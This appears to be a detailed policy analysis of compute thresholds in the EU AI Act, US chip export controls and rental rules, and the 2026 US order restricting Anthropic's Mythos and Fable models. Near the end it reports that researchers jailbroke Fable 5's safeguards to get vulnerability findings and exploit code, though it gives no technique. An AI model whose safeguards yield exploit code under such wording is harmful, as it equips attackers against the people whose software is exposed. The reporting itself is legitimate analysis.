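Besides models above a fixed count of operations, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because this test was tied to 2024 performance, it could have accounted for efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. It would also have required developers to predict performance, and the final bill left it out.

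### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not say when a company that modifies another's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider responsible for the modified version. Under an "indicative criterion" in the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. If the original was classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a model modified this much also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

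The rule applies only to parties other than the original provider. Everything the original provider does to a model after the main training run begins, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a developer's own modifications could have created a new model under the consultation draft.

Under the final version, a provider already above 10^25 must keep assessing risks throughout the lifecycle, while one below it must keep adding up its compute and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Small steps by a single developer therefore add up. But recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment", so a court might decide that training after release doesn't count, and the guidelines would not bind the court.

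The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It says it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but cites no measurement to support one third. A proportion also lets people modifying the largest models use a very large amount of compute without meeting the criterion. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an outsider could use 0.9 × 10^26 to modify it and stay below the one-third limit, although a new model trained with that much compute would be at nine times the EU threshold.

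### Successive modifications

Suppose a provider trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. The one-third trigger is then 1 × 10^25 FLOP. Three companies modify the model in turn, each adding 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. No company reaches the trigger, but together they add 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the original training compute. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 90% more compute would lower test loss by about 9%, compared with about 4% at the one-third trigger.

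The guidelines' rules on modifiers and on estimating compute do not specify whether to add together the compute from successive modifications. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and do not define which model in a chain is the "original". If it is the model that each company received, the trigger rises at every step, because the earlier companies' compute becomes part of the base. The rule that developers must count the compute behind reused weights partly supports this reading.

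| Step | Added so far | Each step against a third of the first model | Each step against a third of the model received | All steps together against a third of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 against 1.0: no trigger | 0.9 against 1.0: no trigger | 0.9 against 1.0: no trigger |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 against 1.0: no trigger | 0.9 against 1.3: no trigger | 1.8 against 1.0: trigger |
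| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 against 1.0: no trigger | 0.9 against 1.6: no trigger | 2.7 against 1.0: trigger |

(All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP.)

If each company used its full allowance, three steps would raise the total from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 with the trigger fixed to the first model, and to 7.1 × 10^25 with the trigger fixed to the model received. Cumulative counting would stop this at the second step in the example, but the second company would then take on the duties even though it added no more than the first. It could do so only if it knew what the first had done.

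A company that knows less about the original model may face a stricter rule. If it can't learn or estimate the original's training compute, and the original was classified as posing systemic risk, the guidelines instead set the trigger at a third of the legal threshold, or about 0.33 × 10^25. Each company in the example would exceed that on its own. The permitted 30% error also matters near a threshold, since a modification reported as 0.9 × 10^25 might have used 1.17 × 10^25.

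Modifications of this size are probably rare. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a rough cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations, which would put each step at about $9 million. Out-Law News reported that during the 2025 consultation, the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to bring its maker under the systemic-risk rules. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

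The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a company as the provider even after a smaller modification that significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But this test also considers one modification at a time, so each of the three companies could truthfully say that its own had changed little.

California's law would not cover the example either. Even if all the training counted, the total of 5.7 × 10^25 would be below the law's threshold of 10^26.

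### Thresholds as a first filter

These gaps matter less if regulators use the threshold only to decide which models to examine first. Ansari defends thresholds as a useful first screen, though one that can't govern what happens after training.

The AI Act partly works this way. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it must supply the evidence and can't rely on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A distilled student model could be designated this way, however little compute its training took. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

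The Commission has to find a model before it can designate it. Developers don't have to notify the Commission when they stay below 10^25 FLOP, and it relies on their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify those figures.

Duties also start later under designation, when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, rather than as soon as the provider crosses the threshold. In the chain of three companies, the Commission would also have to decide which company was the provider.

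### How well compute still tracks capability

Erben and colleagues found that the link between capability and the compute used in the main training run has weakened. They point to heavier use of inference, training data generated by other models, and frequent updates that make it hard to say when a model is new. Pistillo and Villalobos give an example of the effect of inference. On a mathematics benchmark, drawing ten times as many answers from a model helped as much as using five times more training compute.

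Ansari goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That paper classifies controls on deployed models and doesn't measure how compute relates to capability. Even if its claim is true, compute could still predict capability well enough to choose which models to test. Erben and colleagues hold roughly this view, and consider training compute the best measure available before release.

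A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the compute used in leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow fourfold each year while the threshold stays at 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed it at the end of 2024. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer near the frontier and still miss a capable one trained efficiently.

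Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the six-month doubling continued, the Commission would have to raise the threshold about fourfold every year to do that. It could then examine each model more closely, but duties that automatically applied to a model one year, such as testing, could stop applying the next even though the model was no safer.

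France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold before settling the criteria would free some models from automatic duties and leave it unclear when the Commission would reimpose them by designation.

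## Chip exports and compute perimeters

To train a model with more than 10^25 operations in a reasonable time, a developer needs thousands of fast chips, and American companies design most of the fastest. Since October 2022, the United States has used that position to restrict how much computing power companies in China can gather. The first rules were meant to slow China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider goal of keeping Chinese companies from the compute they need for frontier models, civilian as well as military. For most of this period, the rules limited the power of each chip but not the number of chips, so a Chinese company could buy as many chips below the limit as it could afford.

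### What the rules measure

The main quantity, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is almost the same for those.

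The government has also used link speed, the rate in gigabytes per second (GB/s) at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A developer spreads a training run over thousands of chips, which sit idle when the links are slow. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a seller could split one powerful design into several small chips that each fell under a TPP limit, and the buyer could reconnect them. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. It often determines how fast a model can answer a request, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text.

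### Chips made to fit under the line

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, then common in data centres, only just met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had a link speed of 400 GB/s. Falling below one threshold was enough to avoid the licence requirement, so the A800 kept the A100's full processing performance. Nvidia also sold China the H800, a version of the faster H100 with its link speed cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

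A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced link speed with performance density to "close loopholes", Mondaq reports. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. That stopped sales of the A800 and the H800. BIS also tried to anticipate the next redesign by creating a "gray zone" for chips that missed the main threshold but went against the rule's original intention. Sellers had to notify the government before exporting these chips. The zone began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

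Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both parts of the zone. A buyer needed almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, so the H20 was a poor chip for training. But its links were as fast as the H100's and its memory was faster, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350, so it was well suited to running trained models. The 2023 rule did little to prevent that use, just as the training-compute thresholds miss the compute that developers spend on inference.

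"Circumvention" describes the H800 better than the H20. The H800 kept all the processing power that the government wanted to withhold, whereas the H20 had 85% less. Any numerical limit encourages sellers to build up to it, and a seller that cuts performance to comply is doing what the government wanted. If the resulting chip is still too powerful, the government set the limit too high or measured the wrong thing.

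### Licences for the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, which were the H20's strong points. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed a deal for Nvidia to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Officials had become willing to grant licences without changing the technical criteria for requiring them.

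Trump went further in December and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS again set its limits close to the specifications of a product already on sale.

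Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions for exporting the chips. The seller must show that its exports don't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, a third party must test the chips in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. Chips that enter the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff. Most unusually, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity the seller ships to American customers for domestic use.

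This cap was the policy's first limit on total shipments, but it rises with a seller's American sales. A seller that ships 1 million chips to American customers may send 500,000 to China, and one that ships 2 million may send 1 million. The cap protects American buyers from shortages better than it limits Chinese computing power.

Few of the H200 chips reached Chinese buyers. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November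 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

Even the smaller quantity matters, because 10,000 H200s running at half speed could reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in just over three weeks. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could in principle reach it in under ten hours, although nobody could run them all efficiently as one machine.

| Date | Chip | Controlled quantity | Limit | Result for sales to China |
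|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 and H100 | TPP together with link speed | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | Licence needed |
| October 2022 | A800 and H800 | TPP together with link speed | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | No licence needed, because links ran at 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | A800 and H800 | TPP, alone or with density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Licence needed |
| October 2023 | H20 | TPP with density, in the notification zone | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | No licence or notification needed, at 2,368 and 2.9 |
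| April 2025 | H20 | Memory bandwidth and link speed | The H20's own figures | Licence needed |
| July and August 2025 | H20 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Government agrees to grant licences, for 15% of revenue |
| January 2026 | H200 and MI325X | TPP, memory bandwidth and volume | Below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s, and half of US volume | Case-by-case review |

### Which chip to compare with

Nvidia redesigned its chips to comply with the existing export limits by exploiting what those limits didn't measure. The government responded in 2023 by changing what it measured. In 2025 and 2026, the government itself loosened the limits, and how large that change looks depends on which chip you compare the H200 with.

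The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the last chip that the government had allowed before December 2025. This is the least flattering comparison for the policy. The H200 has 3.2 times the TPP of the A100, whose sale the original rule restricted. It has no more processing power than the H800, which Nvidia sold to China legally until October 2023, but its links and memory are faster. The H800 is a weak guide to what the government had meant to allow, because it was on sale only through a gap that BIS then closed. A defender of the policy could still cite it to call the decision a return to an earlier position.

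Officials have preferred to judge chips by how they rank against Nvidia's best product. In a CNBC interview in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended exporting the H20 by saying it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H200 decision fits this pattern, since the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained off limits. Whenever Nvidia releases a new chip, every older one drops a place and its export becomes easier to defend, though the chip is no less powerful.

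The gap between the chips Americans and Chinese could buy also narrowed. In late 2023, the H100 had 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. When BIS opened the way for the H200, Blackwell chips had a TPP of about 36,000 on 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times that of the H200. The newest Blackwell chips do better on 4-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap somewhat, but not to its earlier size. The government was therefore letting China get closer instead of keeping it a constant distance behind.

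All of these steps were large enough to be noticed, and the 2025 reversal and the H200 decision both made headlines. They resemble gradual erosion mainly because officials justified them by comparing each chip with the nearest one in the range, rather than with the computing power the 2022 rule was meant to deny.

### Companies owned by listed companies

A perimeter also has to define who is outside it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that can't receive specified American goods without a licence. The list works by name, so a listed party's subsidiary isn't covered unless BIS lists it too.

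BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule extends a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. A joint venture owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another is therefore covered, because their combined stake is 55%. The venture is then subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). An exporter that has reason to suspect a listed owner but can't establish the percentages may have to apply for a licence.

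The rule has a strict ownership cutoff, so it does not cover a company that is 49% owned by listed parties. It is also hard to comply with. An exporter can check a name against a list in seconds, but tracing shareholders through several countries requires records that may not exist.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce, in return for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Before the year ended, the two countries agreed to extend the truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027 and changed nothing else. The rule will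 return after that date unless BIS acts again.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule has a limited effect on sales of the most advanced chips. Separate rules already restrict sales of these chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia can't freely buy them, whether or not it is listed. The Affiliates Rule would extend restrictions to joint ventures whose ultimate parent is based elsewhere, companies owned by listed parties in other countries, and many less advanced goods.

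A case from November 2026 illustrates the drawback of restricting companies by name. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS added Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips, to the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China, along with six of its affiliates. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, BIS would not have needed to name any affiliate in which Megaspeed owned a stake of half or more, and the restrictions would also have covered any such company that Megaspeed set up later.

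Unlike the changes to the chip limits, the suspension was a trade for minerals. The government never argued that the rule was wrong or that ownership had stopped mattering. A short extension also makes another more likely when it expires. If the truce keeps being renewed two months at a time, the gap could stay open for years without anyone deciding that it should.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced chips without owning any. A company in Shanghai can send its data and programs to a data centre in Indonesia, train a model there and download it, while the chips stay outside China.

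BIS long regarded renting out computing time as outside its powers. Export controls apply when someone ships goods or transfers software or technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as the source of the general view that remote access is not an export. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, when the Commerce Department departed from that view by ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two of its models.

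The view was reasonable when the typical cloud customer was renting office software. It became more important as BIS tightened chip limits, because each restriction on buying made renting more attractive. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether chips that served a Chinese tenant were "for" that tenant. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

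INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia in a deal worth about $100 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The chips were Blackwells, which Nvidia could not sell to China at all. The Indonesian operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer, so it arguably bought them "for" INF Tech, although they never entered China and INF Tech never owned them.

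The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, including through licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had its own version with sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

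BIS acted without it, issuing an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half speed, 750 such chips would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were considerably faster than H200s, and even that many H200s would have been about three times the limit.

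This rule does more to prevent evasion by small steps than the chip thresholds did. It limits total computing power, so an operator can't escape it by using weaker chips. It also counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Sites that don't share work count separately, which makes some sense for training, since a developer can't easily spread a single run over unconnected buildings. Separate counting matters more for inference, where a customer with 700 chips at each of three separate sites can serve as many users as it could with 2,100 in one place.

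The rule also covers changes after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre installs chips for permitted customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit, its operator needs authorisation at that point. This works only if BIS learns of the change, so BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers.

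The threshold is lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. That rule would have let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP to a single recipient in many countries without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The allowance, equal to about 1,700 H100s, reset each January, so a buyer could have accumulated 5,100 in three years. The new limit applies to the access that a data centre provides at any one time and doesn't reset.

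Under one exception, data centres don't need a licence if they provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can train a language model, so how well this exception works will depend on how much the operator knows about what its customers run.

BIS presents the rule partly as a restatement of existing law. It now says the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable, which seems fair. BIS had given the opposite advice about computing services in general and, as WilmerHale points out, had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because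 it thought it needed the authority the act would provide. BIS's best answer is that the new rule restricts the chips and what their owners do with them, which export law has long covered, not the rental service itself. A court may have to decide whether that distinction is valid.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Licensed sales to China at the latest quarterly rate would have come to less than $10 billion. The forecast may also reflect new licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Kress expected other customers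 to take up the supply. Even so, renting had probably become a larger source of computing power for Chinese companies than the licensed sales that Washington had argued over all year.

### Erosion or policy

The people who loosened the limits on chips argued that selling to China would benefit the United States. Lutnick said in the same 2025 interview that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a "disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He had also argued that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the H200 rule by arguing that controls should evolve with technology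 and that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

Critics wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the chips concerned "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also objected to the H200 sales and had introduced a bill to ban them.

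The two camps disagree about what the limit is for. If the purpose is to slow China's military and frontier AI work, allowing a chip with three times the TPP of the A100 defeats much of it, regardless of what Nvidia sells elsewhere. If the purpose is to keep Chinese developers on American chips, the H20 was too weak and the H200 is an improvement. But the second purpose gives no obvious point at which to stop raising the limit. Chinese buyers will stay with American chips only while those chips are clearly better than domestic ones, so the permitted chip has to improve whenever Huawei's does, which leaves no ceiling on Chinese computing power.

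Events in 2026 gave the dependence theory mixed support. Beijing held back H200 imports because it wanted to rely less on American technology, which suggests that it took the danger of dependence seriously. But its ability to turn away 600,000 chips showed that China was less dependent than Lutnick had hoped. Chinese companies, meanwhile, kept renting American chips abroad, which showed that they still wanted them.

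Judging by how the government acted, this was more policy than erosion. Trump announced the H200 decision, BIS published the rule, and members of Congress attacked it openly. Not all controls loosened, either. Morrison Foerster sees a long trend towards wider controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", and the remote-access rule is part of it. The critics' case is strongest on the controls' original purpose. Kessler mentions national security in his defence but doesn't say how much computing power in Chinese hands would be too much, and without such a figure nobody can tell when the next approval would go too far.

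The loosening is also hard to undo. The government can stop granting licences in a day, as Nvidia learned in April 2025, but chips that have already reached China will keep working for years. If the chips are rented instead, the operator can cut off access immediately. A government that wanted to give China some computing power but keep the option of withdrawing it would therefore have a reason to prefer supervised rental to sales. The United States did nearly the reverse in the first ten months of 2026.

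Mast's own bill would take part of the decision away from officials by setting two chip performance thresholds in law. Chips above the lower threshold would need an export licence, and those above the higher one could not be exported to countries of concern. Congress could also block individual licences by joint resolution. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed the objection that it would make it harder for the president to position the country against China. The president would indeed have less freedom to bargain, for example by offering a better chip in the next round of trade talks.

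## Lists of named models and approved users

A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer immediately, and so can a developer that runs a model on its own computers. A developer that considers a model too dangerous for the public can offer it only to approved users, through a trusted-access programme. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with the first of its Mythos models. By mid-June it had quadrupled the number of organisations on its list, released a more heavily guarded version to the public, and then switched that version off for everyone because the US government had restricted foreigners' access to it.

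### From 50 partners to general release

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). Roughly 50 partners had access in early April (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for defence (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*).

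On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Its figures add up to about 200, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) gives the same total, but the law firm Paul Weiss describes a group of 20 that grew to 150. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations but said they were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications groups, as well as many suppliers of widely used code.

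Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of these partners could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would easily have met the criterion of catastrophic harm in April, so the June expansion seems to have applied a similar criterion to more industries.

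In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" to need the most advanced cyber tools, at least a thousand times the number on its list. It was working to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, but wrote that this would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a few trusted Glasswing partners. The two differ in their safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers block cybersecurity requests that look dangerous, along with many that Anthropic knows are probably harmless.

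That largely reconciles the release with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. The safeguards it had described as missing were ones "both strong and precise enough" to let the public use the model's cyber capabilities safely. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, and withheld most of those capabilities. Still, the release replaced a limit on users with a limit on requests. An attacker had to get inside an approved organisation before misusing Mythos Preview, whereas anyone with an account could try to get a request past Fable 5's classifiers.

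### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

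On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to obtain an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or an entity incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's own offices. Export law calls releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States a "deemed export" to the person's home country.

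Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said the department had never used this power before. A section of the export regulations lets BIS demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires no public consultation.

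The regulation fits the order poorly. It concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's order restricted all foreigners, even someone such as a hospital technician in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. This is even more doubtful than it was for rented chips, because a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the code nor the weights. The government could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay responds that a skilled engineer can similarly, with much labor, reconstruct ordinary software's source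 code from its machine-readable version, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop them.

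David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reports. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in his letter.

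### A class of people the provider cannot identify

The order restricted foreigners' access, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because the restriction took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address, a payment card and an approximate location don't establish a user's citizenship.

Checking passports would have solved only part of the problem, because many people reach a model through someone else's software. Suppose an American company builds Fable 5 into its sales system, and 300 employees send requests through one account. Anthropic can recognise the account but not the employee behind each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace indirect uses like this, including by automated agents, and to find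 out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models. The company in the example would have to check its staff records and then build a filter into its sales system. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

If a provider can't tell who belongs to a restricted class, it must either let some members through or shut out people the limit wasn't meant to affect. Because the order carried criminal penalties, Anthropic predictably shut everyone out, and a restriction on foreigners became a recall of a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. The government may not have minded, since the official who spoke to Axios wanted the model "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. But if officials wanted a complete shutdown, they could have ordered one and defended it openly.

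With several months' notice, Anthropic could have verified the nationality of some customers and required companies to vouch for their staff. But it would still have had to collect identity documents on a huge scale, and a foreign intelligence service could probably obtain an American's login anyway.

### Which models the name covers

The order also left people unsure whether it covered Mythos Preview, the model that had started the programme. The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could easily include it, but the Harvard essay quotes another phrase from the letter, "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", which does not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) used the narrower reading and told customers that all its other models would stay available. Techzine reported that Glasswing members were nonetheless confused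 about which models they could still use.

In practice, access varied between organizations. Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Glasswing before the order but then learned that it would get no access. No reading of the letter easily explains both decisions. Anthropic was free to admit ENISA if the order did not cover Mythos Preview. If the order did cover it, Cisco and Dragos could keep the model only by denying it to their foreign staff. Anthropic may have been cautious about a foreign agency while negotiating with the government, but it did not explain its criteria.

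The outcome was also odd for safety reasons. Some organisations could still use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public, while Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards, became unavailable. This could be defended because Mythos Preview had only about 200 approved users, but that reasoning was not in the order, which identified models by name and did not specify which abilities or safeguards mattered.

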